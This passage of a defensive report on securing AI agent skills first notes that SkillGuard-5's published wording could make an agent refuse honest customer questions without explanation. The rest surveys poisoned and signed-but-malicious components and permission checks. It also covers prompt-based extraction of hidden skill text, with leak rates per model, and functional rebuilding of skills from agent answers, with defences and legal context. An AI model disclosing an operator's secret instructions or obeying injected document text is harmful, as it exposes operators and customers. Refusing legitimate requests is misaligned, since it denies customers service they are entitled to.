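A hostile author can also obtain a genuine signature. Help Net Security describes TamperedChef, a campaign that distributed malicious applications rather than skills. The attackers signed the applications with valid certificates of a type for which the issuer checks the company's legal identity. They got the certificates through shell companies registered in the United States, and when an issuer revoked one certificate, they used the next company to get another.

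TrojanPony's malicious skills started a genuine, signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, and the updater then loaded an altered file stored beside it. The updater's signature was valid but did not cover that file. A hash of the whole package would cover both, but it would not reveal the alteration if the altered file had been in the package from the start.

If the first version of a component is already malicious, pinning it only preserves the malicious code. This may be common. Infosecurity Magazine reports that 82% of one group of components flagged by Ox Security, apparently MCP servers, were malicious in the first version the company saw.

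### Deciding how much authority a skill gets

Neither tests nor signatures can rule out a harmful skill, so the firm should also limit what a skill may do. Bhardwaj and Metere both start from a list of permissions the skill declares, but use it differently.

Bhardwaj's system, SkillFortify, analyses a skill without running it and estimates the most access it could need to each resource, on a scale of none, read, write and full control. It compares this estimate with the skill's declared permissions. If the invoice reader's declared permissions only cover reading files but a script opens a network connection, SkillFortify should reject it. Bhardwaj proves that, within the mathematical model, a skill that passes cannot exceed its declared permissions. SkillFortify also produces a lockfile for the skill and everything it depends on, but Bhardwaj leaves signing to a later version.

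On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify had an F1 score of 96.15% and no false alarms, which together imply that it caught 250 of the malicious skills. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but 270 harmless skills are too few to settle the base-rate problem. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.1% (the usual 95% confidence limit of 3 divided by the number of trials). At that rate, and at the prevalence of malicious skills that Liu and colleagues found, only about 12% of alarms would be true.

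The information-flow analysis also found no malicious skill that simple pattern matching had missed. Bhardwaj reports this in the abstract, but the introduction still claims that combining the two methods detects attacks that pattern matching alone would miss. The proof is also easier to apply to scripts than to prose. A sentence in SKILL.md can lead a model to use a permission that belongs to the agent, and Liu and colleagues found most problems in that file.

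Metere's scheme sets out when the software should ask a person before an agent does something irreversible, such as sending an email or making a payment. The software can undo other changes by itself. It asks less often about skills that someone has verified, so that people don't approve requests without reading them.

| Verification level | What someone has established | When an irreversible action needs a decision by a person |
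|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing about its behaviour | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared permissions | When the action is outside those permissions |
| Tested | The skill has also passed tests with hostile inputs | As for "declared", but the software also compares its log with what the skill did and ends the session if they differ |
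| Formal | A tool has proved that the skill stays within its declared permissions | As for "tested" |

A signature alone leaves a skill at the lowest level. The operator sets the level before the session starts, and the agent can't raise it. Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might argue successfully for a higher score. SkillFortify calculates one from a skill's origin, behaviour, community and history, and lowers it if nobody maintains the skill. A score can help the firm compare ten invoice readers, but fixed levels are easier to enforce and audit.

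The two approaches can be combined, since an analysis like SkillFortify's could provide evidence for a verification level. Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, while Metere derives the scheme from working software, only sketches how to evaluate it, and calls the "formal" level aspirational. The rule for actions outside a skill's declared permissions needs clarification before anyone adopts the scheme, because in one passage the software refuses all such actions, while in another a person can approve them. Refusal is better for the invoice reader, which has no good reason to make a payment or contact an outside server.

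The scheme also depends on knowing which skill caused an action. The invoice reader's instructions stay in the agent's context after the agent moves on to another task, and they could still influence an email that the software attributes to a different skill. The firm can reduce this risk by running the invoice reader in its own session, with access to one scanned file at a time, and passing only the extracted text to the intake agent. The intake agent should treat that text like any other supplier document, because a scanned invoice can contain a prompt injection even when the skill that reads it is not malicious.

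## Keeping a hidden skill's text from being disclosed

The firm also needs to protect its own skill, the hidden instructions its agent uses to check invoices. A paying customer may try to get the agent to recite them. The firm can screen requests, tell the agent to keep the text secret and filter its replies. It can also store the most valuable parts where the agent can't read them.

### Why skills are worth stealing

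A skill is self-contained, so a thief can use it without anything else from its owner. A single reply can also hold a whole skill. *Inside the Skill Market (2026)* found that skills for software engineering average 2,078 tokens and that 90% have at most 4,150. Copies also work well in other people's agents. *Skill Constellations (2026)* traced one public web-design skill through 12 generations of copies to 972 adopters on GitHub. Registries don't track such copies, according to *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills (2026)*, so an owner would have trouble finding a stolen one.

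The best market figures for early 2026 are in *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind MemPoison. The paper cites a public dashboard for the skills.sh registry, which showed 90,368 skills, 9,485 publishers and 24.3 million installations on 31 March 2026. *Agent Skills (2026)* had collected 40,285 records from the same registry by 5 February, so the number of skills apparently more than doubled in eight weeks.

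Installations show how widely people use skills, but not what they pay for them. Claw Mart, a marketplace for skills and ready-made agent personas, reported more than 2,000 listings and more than $100,000 in earnings for their creators in April 2026. That averages about $50 per listing, although a few listings may have earned most of the total. Claw Mart sells its goods as downloads, so every buyer gets the text. Customers of a hosted skill can obtain its text mainly through the agent's replies.

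### Why the agent has to read the secret

An agent can't apply a written workflow that isn't in its context (*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills (2026)*), so the model that writes the reply to the customer has the secret in its context. Encryption protects the skill file in storage and controls who can load it, but the agent still has to work from the decrypted text. This applies to the "sealed" skills described in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills (2026)*, which anyone can download but only the holder of a private key can decrypt.

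### Four ways to measure a leak

Suppose the firm's skill contains this rule: "Hold any invoice over 5000 euros if the supplier changed banks within 30 days." A customer gets the agent to reply: "Large invoices, meaning those above 5000 euros, wait when a supplier has a bank account less than a month old." The customer now has the whole rule, but the four measures that Wang and colleagues used give different results for this reply.

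- Exact match asks whether the reply contains the complete text, ignoring capital letters and spaces. The paraphrase scores zero.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. It is twice the length of that series divided by the combined length of the texts. The paraphrase scores only 18%, because the series is just "5000", "euros", "supplier".
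- Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts' meaning. It can detect a paraphrase, but texts on the same subject tend to score high even if one reveals little about the other.
- The leakage ratio is a judge model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much of the skill the reply reveals. It can recognise a paraphrase, but it depends on the judge.

Word overlap can also give a high score to a worthless copy. If the reply repeats the firm's rule but replaces "Hold" with "Pay", it scores 93% on ROUGE-L even though it reverses the instruction. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about an agent that reads a user's calendar. A version with an instruction to refuse the task scored 84%, while a faithful version in a different format scored 27%.

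The firm should therefore not accept "no exact matches" as proof that its skill is safe. It could list the rules that make the skill valuable and have a person check how many of them each reply reveals.

### What the tests found

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker the same access as an ordinary customer. The attacker could send any text through the public interface, as often as needed, and adapt later requests to earlier replies. They could not see the skill's files, the system's configuration or the model's weights.

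GPT-5.4 wrote ten basic requests for the skill's text. The researchers then combined four settings (an educational purpose, a hypothetical situation, a claimed role or none) with three structures (a series of steps, a set of examples or none). This made 12 strategies with ten requests each, or 120 test prompts. Software replaced any prompt that was too similar to an earlier one.

The main tests used OpenCode, a coding agent, with five models. The researchers also tested Claude Code with MiniMax M2.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5. The target was find-skills, a skill of about 837 words and the most popular on skills.sh. The table shows the results without any defence. "Plain request" means that the prompt had no added setting or structure, and the last column is an average calculated from the published results for all 12 strategies.

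| Agent and model | Exact match, plain request | ROUGE-L, plain request | Leakage ratio, plain request | Exact match, all strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 90% | 99% | 0.99 | 79% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.5 | 80% | 99% | 0.99 | 86% |
| OpenCode, MiniMax M2.7 | 40% | 88% | 0.95 | 63% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30% | 86% | 0.95 | 29% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V3.2 | 0% | 28% | 0.69 | 31% |
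| Claude Code, MiniMax M2.7 | 0% | 85% | 0.89 | 30% |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0% | 100% | 0.99 | 0% |

Most of these agents revealed nearly all of the skill's text when the attacker simply asked for it. The exact-match scores of zero understate the disclosure. DeepSeek V3.2 never reproduced the complete text in response to a plain request, but the judge estimated that its replies revealed about 69% of the content. Codex returned almost every word, and Wang and colleagues attribute its zeros largely to faulty character encoding in its output.

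More elaborate requests were not always more effective. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a leakage ratio of 0.95 for plain requests but only 0.42 when the attacker claimed a role, perhaps because the claim made the request look suspicious. The best strategy also varied by skill. The researchers also obtained the skill from the ChatGPT and Claude websites, but present these as case studies and give no success rates.

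The test was easier for the attacker than stealing a real trade secret would be. The skill was public and its text didn't tell the agent to keep it confidential, so printing it on request was not clearly wrong. Wang and colleagues also submitted each prompt up to three times and scored the most revealing reply. If the tries were independent, the average exact-match rate of 48% for plain requests would mean about 20% per try. Each plain-request figure comes from only ten prompts, and the models are no longer the newest. The results are good evidence that agents disclose skills when nobody has tried to prevent it, but the tests with defences are more relevant to the firm.

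### Screening requests, instructing the agent and filtering replies

Wang and colleagues screened requests before the agent received them, using a language model to label each one as harmless or as an attempt to extract the skill. The screen blocked all 120 attack prompts and none of 120 harmless requests about the same skill. But the screening model's instructions described the kinds of pretext that the attack prompts used, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get past it. Even for new attacks of the same kind, blocking 120 out of 120 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 2.5%.

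The next defence adds instructions to the skill itself. The researchers tried a warning at the beginning, warnings at both the beginning and end, and a longer text called SkillGuard-5. SkillGuard-5 specifies what is secret, states that a user's claimed authority doesn't change this, and treats translations and summaries as disclosure. It also gives the agent fixed wording for refusals.

The last defence, LAN, checks each reply before the customer sees it and removes it if the judge's leakage ratio is too high or if the reply shares long passages with the skill. The table compares the average results for plain requests across the five models.

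| Defence | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Cosine similarity | Leakage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 80% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Warning at the beginning | 18% | 58% | 89% | 0.76 |
| Warnings at the beginning and end | 22% | 64% | 90% | 0.75 |
| SkillGuard-5 | 0% | 48% | 83% | 0.67 |
| LAN output filter | 0% | 2% | 14% | 0.05 |

SkillGuard-5 eliminated exact copies but not disclosure, and its effectiveness depended heavily on the model. For plain requests, ROUGE-L fell to 8% with GPT-5 but stayed at 96% with Kimi K2.5, so Kimi still returned nearly the whole file. Wang and colleagues don't report how often SkillGuard-5 led the agent to refuse honest requests. Under its published wording, the agent must refuse whenever it is unsure and never explain why. A customer of the firm who asks why an invoice failed might therefore get an unexplained refusal.

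Experiments on hidden system prompts also suggest that instructions give limited protection. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A simple instruction not to reveal the prompt reduced the similarity between the extracted and true texts by 6.0% on average, though it slightly increased the similarity for Claude. A detailed description of known attacks reduced it by 18.4% on average. These percentages understate the protection if unrelated texts would also score well above zero, but no model's average similarity fell below 0.5.

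The output filter has the best results in the table, but the test favoured it because LAN removes replies with a high leakage ratio, and the same ratio was used to measure what was left. The other measures are more independent, and they also fell sharply for plain requests. The filter did worst against step-by-step requests in a hypothetical setting, where cosine similarity remained at 71% and the leakage ratio at 0.39.

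It is also unclear how well the filter catches translated or rewritten text. Wang and colleagues report that LAN left these replies almost unchanged, while a filter for exact copies removed nearly all of them. One would expect the opposite, because a rewritten reply contains no exact copy to find, and many of the leakage ratios were high enough to trigger LAN. The paper also gives two different pairs of thresholds for LAN. The firm should run its own tests on translated and rewritten text before relying on such a filter.

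Wang and colleagues tested each defence separately and reported no figure for all three together. Running them together on the same 120 prompts would reveal little, since the screening model alone blocked every one. A useful test would need new attacks, written by someone who knows the defences and has tried to get past each one.

### What 120 attempts can do

A thief needs to succeed only once. Suppose that, with all three defences in place, each attempt has a 1% chance of yielding the skill. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 120 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70%.

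By the same calculation, a perfect score on a small test proves little. A defence that fails 1% of the time has a 30% chance of stopping all 120 attacks in a test. Keeping the risk of any leak below 5% over 120 attempts would require a failure rate of about 1 in 2,340. To be reasonably confident of that rate, the firm would need to run about 7,000 independent attacks without a leak.

Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 120 prompts consist of 12 strategies with ten versions each, and all versions of a strategy succeed or fail together. The thief then has 12 independent chances, and the overall risk falls to about 11%. If all 120 prompts succeed or fail together, the risk is 1%.

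Thieves can make their attempts less alike by varying their technique. When Zheng and colleagues repeated a plain request to Claude Sonnet 4, the best similarity score stayed at about 0.80 whether they made three, five or ten attempts. When they chose randomly among techniques, the best score rose from 0.71 with three attempts to 0.87 with ten. Correlation can also hurt the firm after a successful attack, because a request that worked once may work again for anyone who learns of it.

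If the firm limits each account to ten attempts, the risk from one account is about 10%, assuming the attempts are independent. But a thief with 12 accounts has 120 attempts again, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to get. The firm sells to businesses, so it can verify each customer's company registration and payment details before opening an account.

Monitoring helps more because the firm can see most failed attempts. If it suspends an account after the third blocked attempt, the thief has about a 3% chance of success per account and needs 40 accounts to make 120 attempts. This calculation assumes the firm notices every blocked attempt and recognises it as an attack.

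Automatic suspension could also punish honest customers. If 1% of harmless requests set off an alarm, a customer who submits 500 invoices a month would set off about five alarms a month. A person should therefore review an account before the firm closes it. During the review, the firm can pause the account's free-text questions but keep checking its invoices.

The firm may also want to trace a leak after it happens. *SkillCODER (2026)* describes software fingerprinting, which puts different marks in each buyer's copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to its buyer. The firm could adapt this by giving the agent a slightly different wording of the skill for each customer. The marks would help if the text appeared in public, but they would help less if the thief paraphrased it or ran it behind a competing service, where the firm could see only the answers.

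### Moving the secret out of the model's context

The firm can avoid much of this risk by keeping the valuable part of the skill in code or data that the agent can use but not read. Li and colleagues note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that a bundled script keeps its code out of the context. An agent with permission to open files could still read that code, so the firm should run the script on a separate server whose files the agent cannot access.

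For the invoice-checking skill, the division might look like this:

1. SKILL.md tells the agent to extract the supplier, amount, date and account number from the invoice.
2. The agent sends these four values to the checking service.
3. The service compares them with the firm's thresholds, price histories and list of risky suppliers.
4. The service returns "due", "not due" or "hold", with a short reason code.
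5. The agent explains the verdict to the customer.

A customer who extracts all of SKILL.md now learns how to call a service that only the firm's agent can reach. The thresholds and the supplier list never enter the model's context, so no request can make the model repeat them.

Two recent proposals use this approach. *Don't Prompt Your Agents. Equip Them (2026)* puts the working logic in fixed code that people have reviewed, and the model can only choose a function and supply its inputs. *Skill-as-API (2026)* shows callers a skill's description and its input and output types, but keeps its code and system prompt in the owner's process. The software discards any input that the skill has not declared, and it assigns each caller a trust level that drops after three failed tasks in a row.

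Moving a prompt to another server is not enough to protect it if a model there reads it and can reply in free text, because that model might include the prompt in its answer and the first agent might pass it on. The service should check that every answer is one of the permitted verdicts and codes, which are too short to contain a page of instructions.

Restricting the output makes extraction harder even if the secret stays in a prompt. Li and colleagues, who gave the calendar example, found that an existing attack recovered less of the prompt when the system showed users only the final answer and hid the model's reasoning and tool-call records. But their own improved attack recovered more than earlier methods from agents with limited output, so hiding the intermediate steps protects the secret less than removing it from the context.

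The main drawback is reduced flexibility. "Hold invoices over 5000 euros from suppliers with new bank accounts" is easy to write as code, but "Hold an invoice if the goods seem odd for this supplier" is not, because it relies on the model's judgement. Wang and colleagues consider the written workflow the most valuable part of a typical skill and the scripts easier to replace. If they are right, the part many owners most want to protect is also the hardest to move into code.

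The firm also has to build the service, keep it running, and update it when the rules change. Short reason codes also make the product less helpful. A customer whose invoice fails may want to know which limit it exceeded, but every precise answer reveals a rule. The firm could move its thresholds and supplier list to the service first, since they are already structured data, and leave general advice on reading invoices in SKILL.md. Even then, a customer could try to rebuild the skill from its results, and *Agent Skills Matter (2026)* describes a way to infer hidden skills from how agents carry out ordinary tasks.

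## Limiting what customers can rebuild from a skill's results

Moving the firm's thresholds to a separate service keeps them out of the agent's replies, but the verdicts still depend on them, so a customer can work them out by submitting test invoices. This is functional theft, the form of skill theft that doesn't require the skill's text. To find the 5000-euro rule, a customer can submit an invoice for 4000 euros from a supplier with a new bank account, then the same invoice for 6000 euros. If the first is due and the second goes on hold, the limit lies between the two amounts, and a few more invoices will narrow it down. The customer can then find the other rules by varying the date of the bank change, the currency and other details.

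Defences against disclosure rarely detect a customer rebuilding a skill from its results, because every request is an ordinary task and no reply quotes the skill. Hua, Xu and Li (2026), in *Behavioral Skill Reconstruction*, ran 252 such tasks through a detector of extraction attempts and a filter for copied text. The detector flagged 17 tasks, and the filter blocked no replies.

### What the customer can see

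*Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access to a hosted skill. Each level adds to what the customer sees at the previous one.

- Output: the customer sees the final answer and any files the agent returns.
- Trace: the customer also sees which tools the agent called, with what inputs, and what the tools returned.
- Differential: the customer also knows the model and the software around it, and can run the same task without the skill.

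At the Output level, a customer of the firm sees only the word "hold". At the Trace level, the customer might also see the agent look up when the supplier last changed banks, which suggests that the date matters. At the Differential level, the customer can see that the same agent would have approved the invoice without the skill, so the skill must have caused the hold.

### Measuring how much a copy recovers

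A rebuilt skill can score well just because the model was already good at the task. Tsai and colleagues therefore measure only the benefit that the skill adds:

recovered share = (rebuilt score − no-skill score) / (original score − no-skill score)

Suppose an agent judges 40% of difficult invoices correctly without the skill, 90% with the original skill and 83.4% with a rebuilt copy. The copy recovers 43.4 of the 50 points that the original adds, or 86.8%. This share is negative if the copy makes the agent worse, and it exceeds 100% if the copy beats the original. The share is also unreliable when the original adds little. If the original raises the agent's score only from 88% to 90%, a random change of two points in the agent's score with the copy moves the share by 100 percentage points.

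### Rebuilding a skill from traces

SigLeak, which *Agent Skills Matter* introduced in July 2026, works at the Differential level. The attacker starts with a short public description of what the skill is for. A language model writes six varied tasks that require many decisions. The agent does each task twice, the second time with an instruction not to use any skills. The attacker's model compares the two traces and drafts instructions from the differences that recur. It then writes up to six more tasks, in two rounds, to fill gaps in the draft. The attacker doesn't need to know the correct answers to the tasks.

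The researchers tested SigLeak on spreadsheets, office documents, web research, mathematics and a simulated household, with six combinations of model and agent software. The table gives averages over all these tests, and the recovered shares are calculated from the published success rates.

| Skill installed | Tasks completed | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 0% |
| Written from the public description alone | 63.0% | 36% |
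| Summarised from ordinary traces | 63.5% | 42% |
| Rebuilt by SigLeak | 66.7% | 76% |
| Original | 68.8% | 100% |

A model that read the description but never contacted the service got more than a third of the benefit, so that part hardly counts as theft. Comparing paired traces with SigLeak added another 40 percentage points, although the rebuilt skills contained only about a fifth of the originals' specific rules.

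SigLeak also seems to recover details specific to its target. In a test with three skills for searching the same archive of scientific papers, each rebuilt skill resembled its own target more than the other two. One scored 19.6% for similarity to its target and at most 4.2% for the others.

The attack depends on the agent showing its trace and obeying a customer who tells it not to use the skill. The firm controls both, and its service can load the skill for every invoice, whatever the customer writes. A customer could still run a separate agent without the skill, but its behaviour would differ for other reasons too, making the comparison less informative.

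### Rebuilding a skill from answers alone

Daydreaming, from August 2026, is designed to work when the customer sees only final answers. It contacts the service only when rival guesses about the skill predict different results. It starts with single behaviours, such as where a threshold lies or how the skill orders its findings. Next, it drafts several outlines of the whole skill, gives them to the attacker's own agents, and checks which agents' answers match the service's. Finally, it writes the full files and chooses between versions using the same kind of comparison. For example, one version might hold invoices above 5000 euros, while another also holds invoices for exactly 5000.

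Tsai and colleagues tried to steal seven skills from services running on three models. (The paper's abstract mentions four, but the introduction and main results cover three.) Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the attack, and GLM-5.3 then used the rebuilt skills on five tasks that the attacker had not seen. The researchers counted the tasks completed and the intermediate checks passed.

| Skill installed | Checks passed | Recovered share, checks | Tasks completed | Recovered share, tasks |
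|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 0% | 31.4% | 0% |
| Rebuilt from GPT-5.6 Sol | 66.5% | 35.8% | 37.1% | 18.2% |
| Rebuilt from Claude Opus 5 | 76.4% | 71.6% | 40.0% | 27.3% |
| Rebuilt from Kimi K3 | 80.6% | 86.8% | 54.3% | 72.7% |
| Original | 84.3% | 100% | 62.9% | 100% |

For each skill, the attack made about 32 calls to the service and cost between $3.47 and $15.07. The paper's headline figure of 86.8% applies only to Kimi K3's results on intermediate checks. The share of completed tasks matters more to a buyer who needs finished work, and it was much lower for the other two models.

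A simpler attack, which fixed all its tasks in advance, recovered about a quarter of the skills' benefit from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, measured by checks passed. Measured by tasks completed, it recovered 70% and 91%, beating Daydreaming for both models. It did badly on both measures against Kimi K3. SigLeak also did badly in this comparison, passing fewer checks than an agent with no skill, but it made only about seven calls per skill.

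With only five tasks, one unusual result can change the averages considerably. On an audit of software dependencies, the skill rebuilt from Kimi K3 succeeded in 71% of runs and the original in 14%, so part of the "recovered" benefit was not in the original. On a network-intrusion task, the original raised the completion rate from 0% to 100%. None of the rebuilt skills completed that task, though they passed between 40% and 71% of its checks, compared with 15% for an agent without a skill.

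Repeated attacks also gave very different results. With Claude Opus 5 and the default settings, the rebuilt skills passed 76.4% of checks in the main experiment, 78.5% in a later one and 39.5% in a third. The third score is well below the score with no skill. The experiments show that a customer can sometimes rebuild most of a skill from a few dozen answers, but they are too small to predict how often this would happen to the firm.

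### Which skills are hardest to rebuild

Hua and colleagues tested a similar attack, SkillClone, on 30 skills. It also uses only final answers, but it writes a program that imitates the skill. It then looks for inputs for which the program and the service give different answers, and uses these to correct the program. The attack needed between 54 and 82 calls per skill. The table shows the median share of test cases in which the copy gave the right answer. Even a trivial guess gets some answers right, so this figure does not measure how much of the skill was recovered.

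| What the skill mainly contains | Skills | Right answers (median) | Main obstacle for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and decision rules | 5 | 83% | Finding the exact cut-off |
| Tables and other data | 10 | 82% | Covering every entry |
| Combinations of rules | 3 | 87% | Guessing which factors matter |
| Procedures and algorithms | 6 | 77% | Turning observations into a working program |
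| Numerical formulas | 6 | 43% | Recognising the right formula |

Several failed attempts to copy skills show what can protect them. An attacker who submitted 24 test cases couldn't rebuild a codebook with 230 entries. One set of rules depended on a factor missing from the public description, and the copy stayed at 60% until the researchers revealed that factor. In another case, the attacker's model used a better-known formula for comparing weightlifters instead of the skill's formula.

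A patient human expert may get past these obstacles where automated attacks did not. SkillClone failed to find the exact cut-offs in what seems to be the same network-intrusion task that Daydreaming failed on, but when the researchers designed the test cases by hand, the copy got 96% to 100% of answers right.

For the firm, these results complicate the advice to move structured rules into code. Thresholds and simple combinations of rules are the easiest parts to hide from the model, but they are also easy to infer from verdicts. A list of several thousand risky suppliers is harder to rebuild, because the customer would have to ask about each supplier. Hua and colleagues tested only skills with definite right answers, so their results don't show how well a customer could copy the firm's looser guidance, such as holding an invoice if the goods seem odd for that supplier.

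### Why the exact text stays secret, and why that helps little

Tsai and colleagues prove that no customer can be sure of recovering a skill's exact source from its behaviour. Two versions of the firm's skill could differ only in a comment that the agent never reads. For any invoice, both versions would produce the same answers with the same probabilities, so the customer's guess can't depend on which version the firm uses. If both versions are equally likely beforehand, the guess is right at most half the time. The argument holds at all three levels of access, because an unread comment changes neither the answers nor the traces.

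This gives the owner little protection, because a competitor doesn't need the comment. The skill rebuilt from Claude Opus 5 matched only one of the 104 exact constants in the originals but still recovered 71.6% of the benefit on checks.

By the same mathematics, a customer needs few tests to find a single threshold. Suppose the customer knows that the firm's limit lies between 0 and 10,000 euros, and halves the remaining range with each new invoice. Ten invoices are enough to estimate the limit to within 5 euros, and 14 are enough to find it exactly if it is a whole number of euros. If the customer had to choose all ten amounts in advance, the estimate could be wrong by about 455 euros. Defences therefore gain most by making it harder for the customer to choose each test after seeing the last answer.

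### What the defences cost

The table compares the main options. An adaptive attacker is one who knows about the defence and changes the attack to get around it.

| Defence | Cost to honest customers | Tested against an adaptive attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding traces completely | They can't see how the agent reached its answer | Yes, Daydreaming needs no traces |
| Redacting traces | Errors are harder to locate | No |
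| Coarser answers | They get less explanation | No |
| Query limits | Heavy users may run out | Partly, with an attacker who plans within the limit |
| Detection of probing | False alarms delay their work | No |
| Watermark in the skill's text | The agent's work gets somewhat worse | Yes, but only for copied text |
| Watermark in the traces | Traces contain irrelevant steps | No |
| Contract terms | They may test and reuse results less freely | Not applicable |

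Hiding traces makes a skill harder to rebuild. When Tsai and colleagues added traces to the tasks and answers the attacker had from Claude Opus 5, the recovered share rose from 71.6% to 87.0% on checks and from 27.3% to 80.4% on completed tasks. The paper's introduction makes this difference look much smaller because it compares 86.8% without traces on Kimi K3 to 87.0% with traces on Claude Opus 5. Adding a matched run without the skill did not increase recovery further.

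Some customers need traces to find out what went wrong. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) proposes a compromise in which a language model first lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks in the skill that the owner wants to protect. A person removes duplicates from the list, and another model then rewrites the trace, replacing these details with general descriptions. The rewritten trace keeps the final answer, the order of steps and the evidence of tool use.

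On 75 long tasks, three methods of learning from unprotected traces recovered between 44.7% and 67.1% of the skills' benefit. With the redacted traces, all three did slightly worse than using no skill. The redaction relied on the list of protected items. In a separate test with Claude Opus 4.6, a general rewrite without the list still let one method recover 51.6% of the benefit.

Two people rated 50 redacted traces for their usefulness in auditing, and the average was 6.48 out of 10. On that scale, a 5 or 6 means a reader can roughly follow the agent's work but can't locate specific errors, and a 7 or 8 means the workflow is clear but lacks some details. Redaction is therefore a noticeable loss for a customer disputing a verdict. The tests varied how many traces the attacker could consult, but the attacker could not choose the tasks or adapt to the rewriting. Redaction also keeps the final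 answers, which are all that Daydreaming needs.

Coarser answers slow the attack. A customer can work out the rule from one invoice if the firm's reply states that it exceeds the limit by 1000 euros, but needs about 14 invoices if the reply is only "hold". The service's reason codes should therefore name only broad categories, such as "amount" or "bank details", and customers could ask a person for details. Tsai and colleagues agree that limiting precision should help, but warn that answers detailed enough to be useful may still allow customers to copy the skill.

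Making a skill's public description vaguer is a less dependable way to withhold information. When Hua and colleagues removed technical details from the descriptions of 21 skills, the attack's median success didn't change. One copy's accuracy fell from 89% to 10%, but another's rose from 4% to 54%, apparently because the attacker tried a wider range of tests.

Query limits have to be very low to stop this attack. With an average of 25 calls per skill, Daydreaming recovered about 71% of the benefit on checks, and allowing it up to 128 calls raised the share only to about 80%. The firm's customers may submit 500 invoices a month, so a limit that low would also block normal use. Counting calls can also understate how much an attacker has tested, because Daydreaming puts a whole series of cases into one task when it looks for a threshold. The firm should count invoices and charge for each one.

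Looking for patterns across a customer's whole history may be more useful. Warning signs include invoices that are identical except for one field, amounts that get steadily closer to a threshold, and suppliers that appear nowhere else. Hua and colleagues suggest this kind of monitoring as a possible defence but did not test it. An honest customer who corrects a rejected invoice and resubmits it would look similar, and a careful thief could spread the tests over several months or accounts and mix them with real invoices. These alarms therefore need the same human review as alarms about disclosure.

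### What a watermark can prove

Watermarks help an owner prove copying after it has happened. *SkillCODER* adds instructions to a skill that have no effect until the owner sends a secret query. The agent then includes a short note in its reply, and its wording identifies the buyer whose copy leaked. In tests on 18 combinations of model and agent software, the owner recognised protected skills with 99.2% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at or above 86.4% when the attacker knew how the watermark worked or when up to three buyers combined their copies. Adding the watermark lowered usefulness by an average of 9.8 points on a 100-point scale.

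*LoRo-Mark* (2026) avoids that loss by keeping the watermark in a separate branch that runs only for authenticated requests, so normal tasks proceed as before. It is meant to identify copies made by repackaging a whole agent, and the watermark survived when researchers replaced some of the agent's actions or cut the sequence short.

Neither mark is likely to survive functional theft. A customer who submits only invoices never triggers the hidden instructions, so the rebuilt skill won't contain them. The watermarks in *RedAct*, by contrast, appear in the traces themselves, for example as a harmless check of the computer's settings at the start of each task. In small models trained on marked traces, the two simplest marks reappeared in 93.6% to 100% of test runs, with false alarms in at most 1.9%. Marks that depended on what happened during the task reappeared in only 16% to 32%.

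Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a thief could strip out fixed markers, paraphrase them or train the model further. They recommend treating a match as statistical evidence, not proof of ownership. They tested models trained on traces, so their results don't show whether the marks would survive in a rewritten skill file.

The mark would have to be in the answers if they are all a thief sees. The firm could adopt a few arbitrary conventions, such as listing reason codes in an unusual order when they apply equally. This would not harm honest customers, and a competitor's product that followed the same conventions would look suspicious. But the idea is untested, and a thief who noticed the conventions could easily change them.

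### Where learning ends and theft begins

Customers have good reasons to study a service they pay for. An accountant's client gradually learns which expenses the accountant will question, and people don't consider that theft. A company that relies on the firm's verdicts may need to test the skill with invented invoices to find out whether it treats small suppliers unfairly or misses obvious fraud. Tsai and colleagues list auditing and interoperability among the legitimate uses of reconstruction. Competition also depends on companies being free to imitate what a rival's product does.

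The owner argues that it paid to develop the skill. It may have spent years learning which invoices turn out to be fraudulent, while someone might copy the skill with a few dozen queries. If anyone can sell that copy the next day, few companies will invest in such skills, or they will offer them only to customers they trust. The owner can also argue that the only purpose of submitting a series of invented invoices that differ by a few euros is to reveal the rule.

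Trade-secret law gives a skill's owner only partial protection. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 covers valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret, but it does not treat reverse engineering or independent derivation as improper ways of acquiring that information. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive permits people to observe, study and test a product that is on the public market or lawfully in their possession, unless they have a valid legal duty not to. It is less clear how this applies to a hosted skill, which the customer uses but never possesses.

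The scale of the copying may also matter. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. A US appeals court held that taking so many quotes could be improper even though each one was publicly available. A few dozen invoices are far fewer, but they might reveal most of a small skill.

Copyright is more useful against someone who copies the text of SKILL.md than against someone who reproduces what the skill does. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), the EU's highest court ruled that copyright does not protect the functionality of a computer program.

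Contracts can fill some of these gaps. Tsai and colleagues found that companies selling hosted expertise already forbid customers to reverse-engineer the service or use its results to build a competing one. A term like this can create the legal duty that the EU directive mentions, but whether a court will enforce it depends on the country and the wording. The term also binds only the customer who agreed to it, so the firm may have little recourse under the contract against a third party who obtains the rebuilt skill.

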